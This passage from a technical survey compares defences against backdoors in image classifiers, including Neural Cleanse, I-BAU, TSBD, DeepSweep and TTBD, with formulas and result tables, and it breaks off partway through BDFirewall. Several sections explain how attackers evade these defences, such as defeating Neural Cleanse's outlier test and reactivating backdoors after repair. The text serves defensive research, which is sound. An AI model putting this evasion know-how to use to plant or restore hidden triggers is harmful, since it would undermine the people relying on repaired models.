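In the traffic-sign test, any wrong answer to a triggered sign counted as a successful attack, which partly explains the high success rates. Pruning and fine-tuning work well together here because a backdoor designed to evade one is vulnerable to the other.

### Neural Attention Distillation

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, found Fine-Pruning much less effective on a narrow network, where it left an average ASR of 67.0 per cent. They suspect that the last layer had too few neurons for the backdoor to have its own. Their method, NAD, keeps every neuron and uses a fine-tuned copy of the network to guide the repair:

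1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network on a small clean set. This copy is the *teacher*.
2. Train the original network, the *student*, on the same images, both to classify them correctly and to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher.

A convolutional layer produces several grids of activations $F_1, \dots, F_C$, called channels. Adding their squares gives an *attention map*, $A(F) = \sum_i |F_i|^2$, which shows where in the image the layer responds most strongly. For each group of layers $l$, the method compares the teacher's map $A_T^l$ with the student's map $A_S^l$:

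$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta \sum_{l} \left\lVert \frac{A_T^l}{\lVert A_T^l \rVert} - \frac{A_S^l}{\lVert A_S^l \rVert} \right\rVert$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\beta$ sets the weight of the comparison. Dividing by the norms makes the comparison depend only on the pattern of attention, not its overall strength.

With 5 per cent of the training data, NAD cut the average ASR over six attacks from 99.0 to 7.2 per cent, compared with 37.4 per cent for fine-tuning alone. Clean accuracy fell by 2.7 points. But Li and colleagues chose a different $\beta$ for each attack, which a defender cannot do without knowing the attack. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, consider both the remaining ASR and the lost accuracy weaknesses of NAD. Both training steps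 also use only clean images, so NAD cannot repair neurons that clean images never activate.

### Neural Cleanse: recovering the trigger and unlearning it

A defender who knew the trigger could add it to clean images, keep the correct labels, and train the network to ignore it. Wang and colleagues try to recover the trigger from the network. A small patch is enough to make a backdoored network classify images of every class as the attacker's target class, while making it classify them as any other class takes a much larger change.

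For each possible target $t$, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The set $X$ contains clean images, and the loss $\ell$ is low when the classifier $f$ assigns the altered image to class $t$. The second term sums the mask's values, so it penalises large triggers. During the search, the method adjusts $\lambda$ so that $f$ still assigns more than 99 per cent of the altered images to class $t$.

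The search returns a trigger for every class, including those the attacker did not use, so the defender looks for one that is unusually small. If $s_t$ is the size of the mask for class $t$, its anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_t - \operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Suppose seven classes have masks of size 16, 80, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 120. The median is 95 and the MAD is 10, so the smallest mask has an index of 79 / (1.48 × 10), or 5.3. Neural Cleanse flags any small mask with an index above 2. In the experiments, the index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the matching clean models.

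To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues usually took a tenth of the training data, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of those images while keeping their correct labels, and trained the model on this set for one pass. The ASR fell below 7 per cent in all six models, including the four that clean fine-tuning had left above 93 per cent. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points.

Unlearning can work even when the recovered trigger does not look like the original. It worked in the two models built around particular neurons, where the recovered trigger was less than a fifth of the original's size and in a different place. Pruning was less effective. When Wang and colleagues pruned 30 per cent of one layer in one of these models, the recovered trigger's ASR fell to 10.1 per cent, but the original trigger's ASR was still 87.3 per cent.

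An attacker can defeat the outlier test by making the target class look ordinary. On traffic signs, the test failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, or when more than eight of the 43 classes had their own triggers. When nine triggers shared one target, the defender had to repeat the search and repair three times. For source-specific backdoors, the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes. Computation grows with the number of classes, and a full search could take up to 17 days on a face recognition model covering 2,622 people, although stopping unpromising searches early saves much of that time.

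### I-BAU: training against the worst trigger

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, avoid both the search over classes and the outlier test. Their method, I-BAU, looks for one pattern $\delta$ that does the most damage when added to every clean image, and changes the weights $\theta$ to limit that damage:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le C} H(\delta, \theta), \qquad H(\delta, \theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

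The maximisation is a search for a pattern that causes any wrong answer, so the defender does not need to know which classes the attacker chose or how many. The main assumption about the trigger is that the pattern's size is at most $C$.

A simple approach would alternate between finding the worst pattern and training against it, but Zeng and colleagues found this unstable. When the weights change, the worst pattern changes too. If $\delta(\theta)$ is the pattern found for weights $\theta$, the full gradient is

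$$\nabla_\theta H + \big(\nabla \delta(\theta)\big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta H$$

The simple approach uses only $\nabla_\theta H$, which treats the pattern as fixed. This is safe if the search has found the exact worst pattern, which it rarely does. The added product accounts for how the pattern changes with the weights, and I-BAU approximates it without storing every step of the search.

On CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of seven single-target attacks from 98 per cent or more to between 3.4 and 18.3 per cent, and usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points. A trigger with no effect would have an ASR of about 10 per cent. I-BAU took about seven seconds, compared with more than six minutes for Neural Cleanse. With only 100 clean images, it cut one attack's ASR to 4.0 per cent, but accuracy fell from 84.9 to 76.9 per cent.

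### Finding backdoor neurons by unlearning clean data

Fine-Pruning looks for neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (NeurIPS 2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues instead measured how much each neuron's weights changed during unlearning. They trained backdoored networks to do worse on clean images and, separately, to do worse on triggered ones, and found that the same neurons tended to change most in both cases. A defender with only clean images can therefore estimate which neurons matter to the backdoor.

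Their method, TSBD, has two stages. In the first, the defender makes a copy of the network and trains it to do worse on clean images until its accuracy is about 10 per cent. If $\theta_{ki}$ is the $i$th weight of neuron $k$ in the original and $\theta'_{ki}$ is the same weight in the damaged copy, the neuron's weight change is

$$\text{NWC}_k = \sum_i |\theta'_{ki} - \theta_{ki}|$$

A neuron whose weights go from (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) to (0.9, −0.3, 0.1) has a change of 0.5. The defender selects the 15 per cent of neurons with the largest changes. In the original network, the defender then zeroes the 70 per cent of these neurons' weights that changed most.

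The first stage removed the backdoor almost completely in four tests but lowered clean accuracy to 81–83 per cent. The second stage recovers accuracy by fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning brought part of the backdoor back, raising the attack success rate (ASR) of the hidden-bit-string attack from 0 to 7.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large gradients, because neurons in backdoored networks tend to have larger gradients than those in clean ones. With the penalty, the ASR was 1.7 per cent.

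The table gives the ASR (%) that Lin and colleagues measured after each repair. The poisoning rate was 10 per cent and the clean set was 5 per cent of the training data. The averages cover eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Repair | BadNets | Blended | Hidden bits | Input-aware | WaNet | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
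| None | 95.0 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 89.7 | 97.3 | 91.3 | 99.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 1.7 | 17.1 | 34.8 | 92.1 | 40.9 |
| Fine-Pruning | 57.1 | 99.3 | 83.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 54.7 | 91.8 | 65.1 |
| NAD | 2.1 | 97.7 | 77.4 | 1.7 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 91.8 | 29.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.3 | 99.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 27.2 | 90.7 | 33.3 |
| I-BAU | 1.2 | 50.5 | 4.0 | 27.1 | 5.2 | 17.4 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
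| TSBD | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 91.7 | 1.0 |

The older methods have very uneven results. NAD cut the Blended attack's success rate to 4.0 per cent in its original paper but had almost no effect on it here. Neural Cleanse left the Blended model unchanged, presumably because no mask was small enough to flag. Its success against the input-aware attack is surprising, because that attack has no single trigger to recover. Fine-tuning alone did nearly as well, so the extra training probably removed the backdoor, regardless of what pattern the search had found. Lin and colleagues attribute I-BAU's failure on Tiny-ImageNet to the dataset's 200 classes. TSBD was consistent across these tests but less effective at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent.

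### Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense

The tests above leave out triggers that are natural objects, such as glasses worn by different people in different photographs. For *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (ICCV 2025), Amula, Samavedam and colleagues built a set of celebrity faces to test sunglasses, tattoos and masks as triggers.

Their method, PGBD, works on the average activation of each class, called its *prototype*. A trigger moves an image's activation from its own class towards the target class, so the repair penalises movement in that direction. Let $P_c$ be the prototype of an image's true class, $P_t$ that of the target class, and $g$ the gradient of the distance between the image's activation and $P_c$. The fine-tuning loss is

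$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \frac{g \cdot (P_t - P_c)}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert P_t - P_c \rVert}$$

In activation space, $g$ points from the prototype $P_c$ to the image. If $P_c$ is at (0, 0) and $P_t$ at (4, 0), an image at (1, 1) gets a penalty of 0.71 and one at (−1, 1) gets −0.71. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need the target class, which Neural Cleanse can supply. A variant of the method doesn't need the target class either.

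PGBD cut the attack success rate (ASR) of a sunglasses trigger from 86.2 to 5.0 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent after fine-tuning and 82.9 per cent after I-BAU. But it also lowered clean accuracy from 93.3 to 71.7 per cent, so more than a quarter of ordinary faces would be misidentified. PGBD worked better against tattoo and mask triggers, leaving ASRs of 2.4 and 3.3 per cent respectively. Accuracy rose by 8 points for tattoos and fell by 6 for masks. On Tiny-ImageNet, PGBD left ASRs of 14 to 21 per cent and lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points.

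Amula and colleagues describe this as the first successful defence against natural-object triggers. Liu and colleagues had removed a sunglasses backdoor in 2018, but they had pasted the same pair of sunglasses onto every face.

Large comparisons give reason to be cautious about the results researchers report for their own methods. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compares 16 repair methods against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones. The comparison did not include TSBD or PGBD.

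### How easily a repaired backdoor comes back

All of these results measure whether the original trigger still works immediately after the repair. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested what happens when someone trains the repaired model again. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 images, with less than 1 per cent as many poisoned images as in the original attack. If the original attack poisoned 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, that is fewer than 50 poisoned images.

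All five repair methods tested, including I-BAU, quickly lost much of their protection when the repaired models were trained further on data containing a few poisoned examples. The attack success rate (ASR) rose back to about 82 per cent on average for ANP, a pruning method, and 85 per cent for FST, a fine-tuning method. Models that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training, so the repaired models must have retained something of the old backdoor. This could matter to a user who repairs a downloaded model and then adapts it with outside data that contain a few poisoned examples.

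Some repairs lasted through retraining. When Min and colleagues fine-tuned the model on images with the real trigger and correct labels, the ASR stayed low. They explain the difference by comparing models along a straight line between the backdoored and repaired weights. Ordinary repairs stop close to the region where the backdoor works, while training on the real trigger moves the model further away. Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization, recovers an approximate trigger and computes each update using a model partway between the current and backdoored models. This moves the repaired model further from the backdoored one, and its ASR stayed lower after retraining.

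An attacker may not need to change the weights at all. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how much of a backdoor survives inside a repaired model. They identified the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared their activations on triggered images. Let $S_D$ be the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models in one layer, and $S_C$ the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one. The layer's score is

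$$\frac{S_D - S_C}{1 - S_C}$$

and the *backdoor existence coefficient* is the average over all layers. It is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. If $S_D$ is 0.9 and $S_C$ is 0.4, the score is 0.83. Across the repairs that Zhu and colleagues examined, the coefficient stayed high even when the ASR was close to zero.

They then searched for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work again. An attacker can run this search using the repaired weights, repeated queries that return the model's scores, or other models that the attacker has repaired in the same way. The searches succeeded across a range of attacks and repairs.

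A successful reactivation attack does not by itself prove that the old backdoor survived, because small, carefully chosen changes to an input can also fool clean models. The first version of a similar attack by Min and colleagues also worked on clean models, so they added a penalty for fooling a model without the backdoor. The comparison of neurons and the retraining experiment are therefore stronger evidence than reactivation alone. Together they mean that a low ASR after repair shows only that the tested trigger has stopped working.

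### TARE: comparing the repair with a model that was never poisoned

Papers on repair usually measure its side effects by how much accuracy the backdoored model loses. Liu and colleagues noticed in 2017 that a clean network lost about as much accuracy from retraining as the backdoored ones. Xu and colleagues built a method on this observation and called it TARE, after the container weight that a scale subtracts. For each backdoored model, they trained a twin with the same settings and random seed but almost no poisoned data, then repaired both in the same way. The twins usually had ten poisoned images because BackdoorBench does not allow a poisoning rate of zero. Xu and colleagues accepted a twin only if its attack success rate was below 5 per cent.

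The *tare* is the accuracy that the twin loses. These are the average clean accuracies (%) for fine-tuning with BadNets on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Before repair | After repair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 91.65 | 90.64 | 1.01 |
| Twin | 93.71 | 93.58 | 0.13 |
| Difference | 2.06 | 2.94 | 0.88 |

A paper would normally report a loss of 1.01 points. The twin had no backdoor to remove but still lost 0.13 points, so that part of the loss is due to fine-tuning itself. The table below gives the same comparison for other repairs, averaged over the runs that brought the ASR to 5 per cent or less. SAU is another method that trains against artificial triggers.

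| Repair | Reported cost (points) | Tare (points) | Reported cost minus tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| Average | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.36 |

On average, repair reduced the accuracy of backdoored models by only 0.36 points more than that of models with no backdoor. Xu and colleagues show that the data are not enough to attribute this difference to removing the backdoor, because the backdoored models started 2.06 points lower and some repairs raise a low starting accuracy whatever caused it. They therefore report both the 0.36-point difference and the 2.42-point gap in final accuracy, and do not correct the published accuracy losses.

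Low starting accuracy can also make some repairs appear to improve a model. Training normally ends with a falling learning rate, which raises accuracy. BackdoorBench trains its WaNet, input-aware and BPP models for 100 passes, far fewer than the original attacks used, and schedules the first learning-rate reduction for pass 100, so it never takes effect. Fine-tuning then gives these models the accuracy gain they missed in training.

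To confirm this, Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule. They averaged the tare of fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD:

| Twin | Falling learning rate: accuracy before repair (%) | Tare (points) | Constant learning rate: accuracy before repair (%) | Tare (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 94.18 | 0.78 | 91.50 | −1.84 |
| BadNets | 93.71 | 0.50 | 91.09 | −2.08 |

A negative tare means accuracy rose. Its sign followed the schedule in 131 of 132 comparisons, so the gain comes from incomplete training rather than from removing a backdoor.

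This problem affects one of the results above, Lin and colleagues' report that TSBD raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.34 to 91.70 per cent. Without the WaNet and input-aware models, their figures show an average loss of about 0.25 points. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD on WaNet twins, accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the original schedule and fell by 2.59 points with a decreasing learning rate. Xu and colleagues also read 48 papers proposing defences and found one other whose claim of repair without loss of accuracy depended on the same problem.

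The finding does not change how repairs rank against the same attack, because every repair starts from the same model, and it does not affect the measured ASRs. It mainly changes what a defender should expect to pay for a precaution. If a model has a backdoor with probability $p$, the expected cost is

$$(1-p) \times \text{tare} + p \times \text{reported cost}$$

At a probability of 1 per cent, the loss from I-BAU would be about 5.7 points on these models, not the reported 3.85. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which unlearns the examples that a network learns fastest, reduced the twins' accuracy by 33 points, so it is a poor precaution for data that may be clean. Neural Cleanse should cause no loss when there is no backdoor, but it flagged 5 of the 11 BadNets twins, and repairing those caused an average loss of 2.7 points.

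A defender does not know which examples are poisoned and so cannot build an exact twin. Xu and colleagues suggest using a separately trained clean model instead. This substitute estimated the repaired twin's accuracy to within 0.7 points on average for fine-tuning, NAD, Fine-Pruning and SAU, but was much less accurate for the other methods. Their experiments covered only small image datasets and a few convolutional networks. The amount of clean data also matters. Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1 per cent of the training data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

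### Repair or retraining from scratch

A defender who has the training data can filter it and train a new network instead. The new network does not use the old weights, so it avoids the problem that Min and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues point out that adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning makes repair more like retraining. With enough noise, it amounts to training from scratch.

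If the filter misses any poisons, retraining on the filtered data can plant the backdoor again, as happened with Adap-Blend after all three filters that Qi and colleagues tested. Repairing the model does not require poisoned examples to be distinguishable from clean ones. The published ASRs cannot be used to judge which approach is better, because Qi and colleagues used 150 poisons in 50,000 images, while Lin and colleagues used 5,000. A high poisoning rate makes the poisons easier to filter and also made TSBD more effective.

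Filtering with spectral signatures lowers accuracy by about one point on a training set without poisons, which is within the range that Xu and colleagues measured for repairs. Filtering and repair differ much more in computing time. In 2018, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a standard image network in under an hour, while training it from scratch could take more than six days.

Filtering can also help with repair. One of the lasting repairs in the experiments by Min and colleagues used real triggered images with correct labels, which a defender normally lacks. If a filter finds even some of the poisoned images, the defender could correct their labels and fine-tune the model on them. Someone who has downloaded only the weights could not do this, because they have no poisoned data to search.

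## Pipelines that combine stages and what they measured

Researchers have combined repair with filtering, with input reconstruction, or with input screening. A fair test of a combination runs each stage alone and then both together, on the same models and attacks.

### DeepSweep: retraining the model and transforming its inputs

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPSWEEP*, come closest to such a test. They fine-tune a backdoored model on distorted clean images, which is model repair, and then distort every input at run time, which is input reconstruction. Both steps use ordinary image transforms such as rotation, blurring and compression. Qiu and colleagues call a set of transforms applied together a *policy*, and they searched a library of 71 transforms for two good ones:

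1. Apply each transform to 200 clean and 200 triggered images for each of three attacks. Keep it if clean accuracy stays above 70 per cent on all three.
2. Take the six remaining transforms with the lowest average attack success rate (ASR). These six make up the fine-tuning policy.
3. Apply that policy to 10,000 clean images and train each backdoored model on them for five passes.
4. Try every combination of the six transforms on the inputs of the fine-tuned models. The combination with the lowest ASR becomes the input policy.

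No single transform was enough. The best of the six still left an average ASR of 58 per cent on the original models.

The fine-tuning policy first distorts the image as a lens would, then applies three versions of a median filter, which removes small specks by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. It then shrinks and pads the image at random, as ShrinkPad does, and finally shifts, rotates and rescales it at random. The input policy uses only two of the median filters and the final random shift, rotation and rescaling.

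The search used three attacks, each with a different kind of trigger. One puts a watermark across celebrity faces, designed to activate particular neurons in the network. The other two make small changes to CIFAR-10 images. The L2 attack limits the overall size of the change, and the L0 attack limits the number of pixels changed. Qiu and colleagues kept five more attacks for validation.

The table gives the results for the three search attacks. Each cell lists ASR (%) and then clean accuracy (%).

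| Defence | L2 perturbation | L0 perturbation | Watermark on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 / 90.0 | 99.0 / 89.5 | 100.0 / 96.0 |
| Six transforms on inputs, no fine-tuning | 42.0 / 61.0 | 13.5 / 64.5 | 36.0 / 40.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0 / 78.5 | 11.0 / 80.0 | 0.0 / 90.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then the same six transforms on inputs | 20.5 / 79.0 | 8.0 / 80.5 | 1.0 / 84.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then the three selected transforms on inputs | 18.0 / 81.0 | 8.0 / 82.5 | 1.0 / 91.0 |

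On the L2 attack, either part alone left an ASR of about 40 per cent, and using both roughly halved it. Fine-tuning also reduced the accuracy lost to the transforms. The six transforms lowered accuracy by 29, 25 and 56 points on the original models, but models fine-tuned on images distorted in the same way were only 11, 9 and 12 points below the undefended level. In *GYM*, Zeng, Qiu and colleagues describe a version of the same design and give this as a reason for using heavy distortion in training and lighter distortion at run time. They add that someone who has the poisoned training set could instead distort that set and train a new model on it.

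For the watermark on faces, fine-tuning alone brought the ASR to zero, so the input stage added no protection, and testing only this trigger would have made that stage look unnecessary. When the trigger was a small square, fine-tuning alone left an ASR as high as 100 per cent, and adding the input transforms reduced it to 1.5 per cent.

The advantage of three input transforms over six is less certain. Each rate comes from 200 images, so the difference between 20.5 and 18.0 per cent is five images. Qiu and colleagues also chose the three transforms because they did best on these attacks. The experiment does not test the three transforms without fine-tuning. It also does not test fine-tuning on undistorted images, which would show how much of the repair comes from the distortion and how much from extra training.

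### Results on the other attacks

The validation attacks are a fairer test because they were not used in the search, although most use similar kinds of trigger. The table compares the ASR (%) of all eight attacks under DeepSweep and three other defences. "Pruning" is the first part of Fine-Pruning, and the next column adds one pass of fine-tuning on clean images.

| Attack | No defence | DeepSweep | Pruning | Pruning and fine-tuning | ShrinkPad |
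|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 perturbation, CIFAR-10 (search) | 98.5 | 18.0 | 99.0 | 93.5 | 73.5 |
| L0 perturbation, CIFAR-10 (search) | 99.0 | 8.0 | 88.0 | 81.0 | 98.5 |
| Watermark, faces (search) | 100.0 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Watermark, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 19.5 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 4.0 | 23.5 | 14.0 | 7.5 |
| Square, faces | 100.0 | 1.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.5 |
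| BadNets, traffic signs | 98.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 54.5 | 8.0 |
| BadNets all-to-all, CIFAR-10 | 67.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 13.0 |
| Average ASR | 95.4 | 5.3 | 54.7 | 64.2 | 50.2 |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.7 | 83.1 | 84.1 | 88.2 | 83.7 |

DeepSweep was the only one of these defences to keep the attack success rate (ASR) below 20 per cent on every attack, and it lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points. The published averages are slightly wrong because the all-to-all figures come from the version with six input transforms. With the three selected transforms, the ASR for that attack was 3.0 per cent and accuracy was 67.0 per cent instead of 76.5. Correcting this changes the average ASR to 5.4 per cent and the average accuracy to 81.9 per cent.

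Liu and colleagues introduced pruning and fine-tuning as a pair in 2018 and found that they complemented each other. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, however, fine-tuning after pruning raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 19.5 to 65.0 per cent for the CIFAR-10 watermark and from 2.0 to 54.5 per cent for traffic signs. They suggest the model relearned features of the trigger. The fine-tuning images contained no triggers, so the model probably recovered general features that the backdoor also used. Lin and colleagues saw a smaller rise in ASR when they fine-tuned a network after removing its suspicious weights.

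A second stage can therefore undo part of the first, and measuring clean accuracy does not reveal this. Fine-tuning raised average clean accuracy by about four points, so a defender without triggered images to test on would have seen it as a clear improvement.

Qiu and colleagues did not test DeepSweep against an adaptive attacker. They argue that its random transforms would make such an attack difficult, and suggest choosing at random among several input policies. But random placement did not protect ShrinkPad from attackers who prepared for it. DeepSweep's search also excluded natural objects such as glasses, which Qiu and colleagues consider outside its scope.

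### PAD-FT: choosing clean data, clipping activations and fine-tuning

DeepSweep needs 10,000 trusted images. *PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) instead takes a reference set from the poisoned training data and uses it for two kinds of repair.

They first run the backdoored model on its own training set and select the images with the lowest loss in each class. The loss is symmetric cross-entropy, which is less affected by wrong labels than ordinary cross-entropy. The experiments used 2,500 images, 250 from each CIFAR-10 class.

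This rule is surprising because Anti-Backdoor Learning treats the images with the lowest loss as poisoned. A fully trained model also fits most clean images well, so the two groups may overlap more than they do early in training, but the images selected from the target class could still include many poisons. Because the rule selects the same number of images from every class, at most 250 of the 2,500 can be poisoned if the attacker uses one target label. That is still a much higher share than the eight in 1,000 that disabled I-BAU when Zeng and colleagues tested it.

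The next step is *activation clipping*, which puts a ceiling on the output of each activation layer. Suppose a unit produces values between 0 and 3 on clean images and 12 when the trigger is present. A ceiling of 3 would leave the clean images unchanged and remove most of the trigger's effect. If $F$ is the original model, $\bar{F}$ is the clipped one, $D_c$ is the set of $N_c$ selected images and $z_l$ is the ceiling for layer $l$, the method minimises

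$$\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{x \in D_c} \mathrm{MSE}\big(\bar{F}(x), F(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_l \lVert z_l \rVert_2$$

The mean squared error (MSE) keeps the clipped model's outputs close to the original ones, and the second term lowers the ceilings, so a larger $\lambda$ clips more strongly.

Finally, PAD-FT fine-tunes only the last layer. The loss rewards predicting the correct label and giving the same prediction when an image is flipped or its brightness or contrast changes. Training one layer is quick, but it cannot remove trigger features from the layers below.

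Xu and colleagues report results before and after this last step. They also compare PAD-FT with MM-BD, an earlier method that clips activations using trusted clean images. The table averages their results over BadNets, Blended and WaNet at poisoning rates of 5 and 10 per cent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 ASR (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 ASR (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
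| None | 96.5 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 69.9 |
| Clipping with trusted images (MM-BD) | 18.7 | 85.5 | 0.3 | 61.3 |
| Clipping with selected images | 18.6 | 84.7 | 0.3 | 64.6 |
| Clipping with selected images, then fine-tuning | 8.1 | 84.2 | 0.2 | 58.1 |

Comparing the two clipping rows indirectly tests the selection step. Clipping worked about as well with selected images as with trusted ones, so any poisoned images among those selected did little harm. But Xu and colleagues do not report how many poisoned images they selected. As they enlarged the selected set on CIFAR-10, the ASR first fell and then rose, and they attribute the rise to more poisoned images entering the set.

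Fine-tuning more than halved the ASR on CIFAR-10 with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, clipping had already stopped almost every trigger, so fine-tuning brought almost no benefit and lowered accuracy by another 6.5 points. The last layer had only 25 images to learn from for each of that dataset's 100 classes. A defender who cannot measure the ASR would not know whether fine-tuning was worth adding. Xu and colleagues did not test fine-tuning without clipping, so its effect on CIFAR-10 may depend on the clipping that came before it.

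### Repairing a model with the attacker's own inputs

A defender who has only a model's weights may receive triggered images once the model is in use. *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2024) uses these images to repair the model. Its method, TTBD, picks out the most suspicious inputs from an unlabelled batch and uses them to find and prune backdoor neurons. In most of the paper's experiments, the batch had 100 images, ten of which carried a trigger.

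To score an image, TTBD temporarily prunes neurons that respond strongly to it and that appear unimportant to the batch as a whole. It then counts how many predictions in the batch change. If $y_i$ is the original prediction for image $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction after pruning, the score is

$$\mathrm{PCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \ne y_i]$$

Pruning guided by a triggered image tends to remove backdoor neurons, so the model also stops assigning the attacker's label to the other triggered images. Pruning guided by a clean image changes only the predictions for clean images. Triggered images should therefore have higher scores, and TTBD selects the six images with the highest scores.

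The repair step uses *Shapley values*, which game theorists use to divide the result of a joint effort among its participants. Here the participants are neurons. Let $V(S)$ be the performance of the network when only the neurons in $S$ are active. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change in $V$ when it joins the others, taken over all orders in which they might join:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\big]$$

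Here $\pi$ is a random order and $S_\pi^i$ is the set of neurons already active when neuron $i$ joins. Suppose neurons A and B give an ASR of 100 per cent together, while A alone gives 60 per cent and B alone gives 20 per cent. A adds 60 points if it joins first and 80 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 70. B adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30. These values reflect how neurons work together, unlike activations measured on one neuron at a time. A real network has far too many orders to try, so Guan and colleagues estimate the values from about 40 random ones.

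TTBD estimates each neuron's importance to the backdoor from the suspicious images, and its importance to normal performance from the whole batch, using the model's own predictions as labels. It prunes neurons that matter a lot to the backdoor but little to normal performance. It doesn't fine-tune the model afterwards, so it needs no clean reference set.

Guan and colleagues tested the two stages by replacing one at a time. They also tried an existing detector, TeCo, which corrupts an image in several ways and checks whether the predicted label is equally robust to each. The table gives averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

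| Network | How images are selected | How neurons are selected | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No defence | – | 88.2 | 92.3 |
| ResNet-18 | At random | Shapley values | 65.2 | 83.7 |
| ResNet-18 | TTBD's score | Activations | 16.4 | 88.2 |
| ResNet-18 | TTBD's score | Shapley values | 2.3 | 89.7 |
| ResNet-18 | TeCo | Shapley values | 1.6 | 89.4 |
| VGG19 | No defence | – | 85.4 | 89.9 |
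| VGG19 | TeCo | Shapley values | 65.6 | 87.5 |
| VGG19 | TTBD's score | Shapley values | 2.6 | 87.6 |

In TTBD, the repair depends on the detector. TeCo worked well on the ResNet, but its AUROC on VGG19 was about 0.5, no better than guessing, and the same repair then left most backdoors in place. The second stage therefore adds no protection against triggers that the first misses. In DeepSweep, by contrast, each stage can stop a trigger that the other misses.

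The method also needs enough triggered inputs. When these made up 1 per cent of inputs and some batches had none, Guan and colleagues pooled 20 batches and combined both detectors. This left an ASR of 5.7 per cent and an accuracy of 84.5 per cent. If an attacker triggered the backdoor once in 10,000 inputs, triggered inputs would be a hundred times rarer than in this test. TTBD selects its six images even from a clean batch, and the test with random images, where accuracy fell by 8.6 points, suggests that this could make the model less accurate. Some attacks will also succeed before the defender has collected enough examples to repair the model.

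TTBD uses real triggers, like one of the lasting repairs that Min and colleagues tested. But TTBD prunes the model instead of retraining it, so its repairs may not last as well.

### BDFirewall: three kinds of reconstruction

A pipeline can also combine several methods of the same kind. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, join three reconstruction methods, each designed for a different type of trigger. The defender needs no access to the classifier, not even to its predictions, but does need clean images similar to those it will receive. The three stages run in this order:

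1. *Patch removal.* One network marks areas that do not belong in the image, and another fills them in. Both learn from clean images with random artificial patches.
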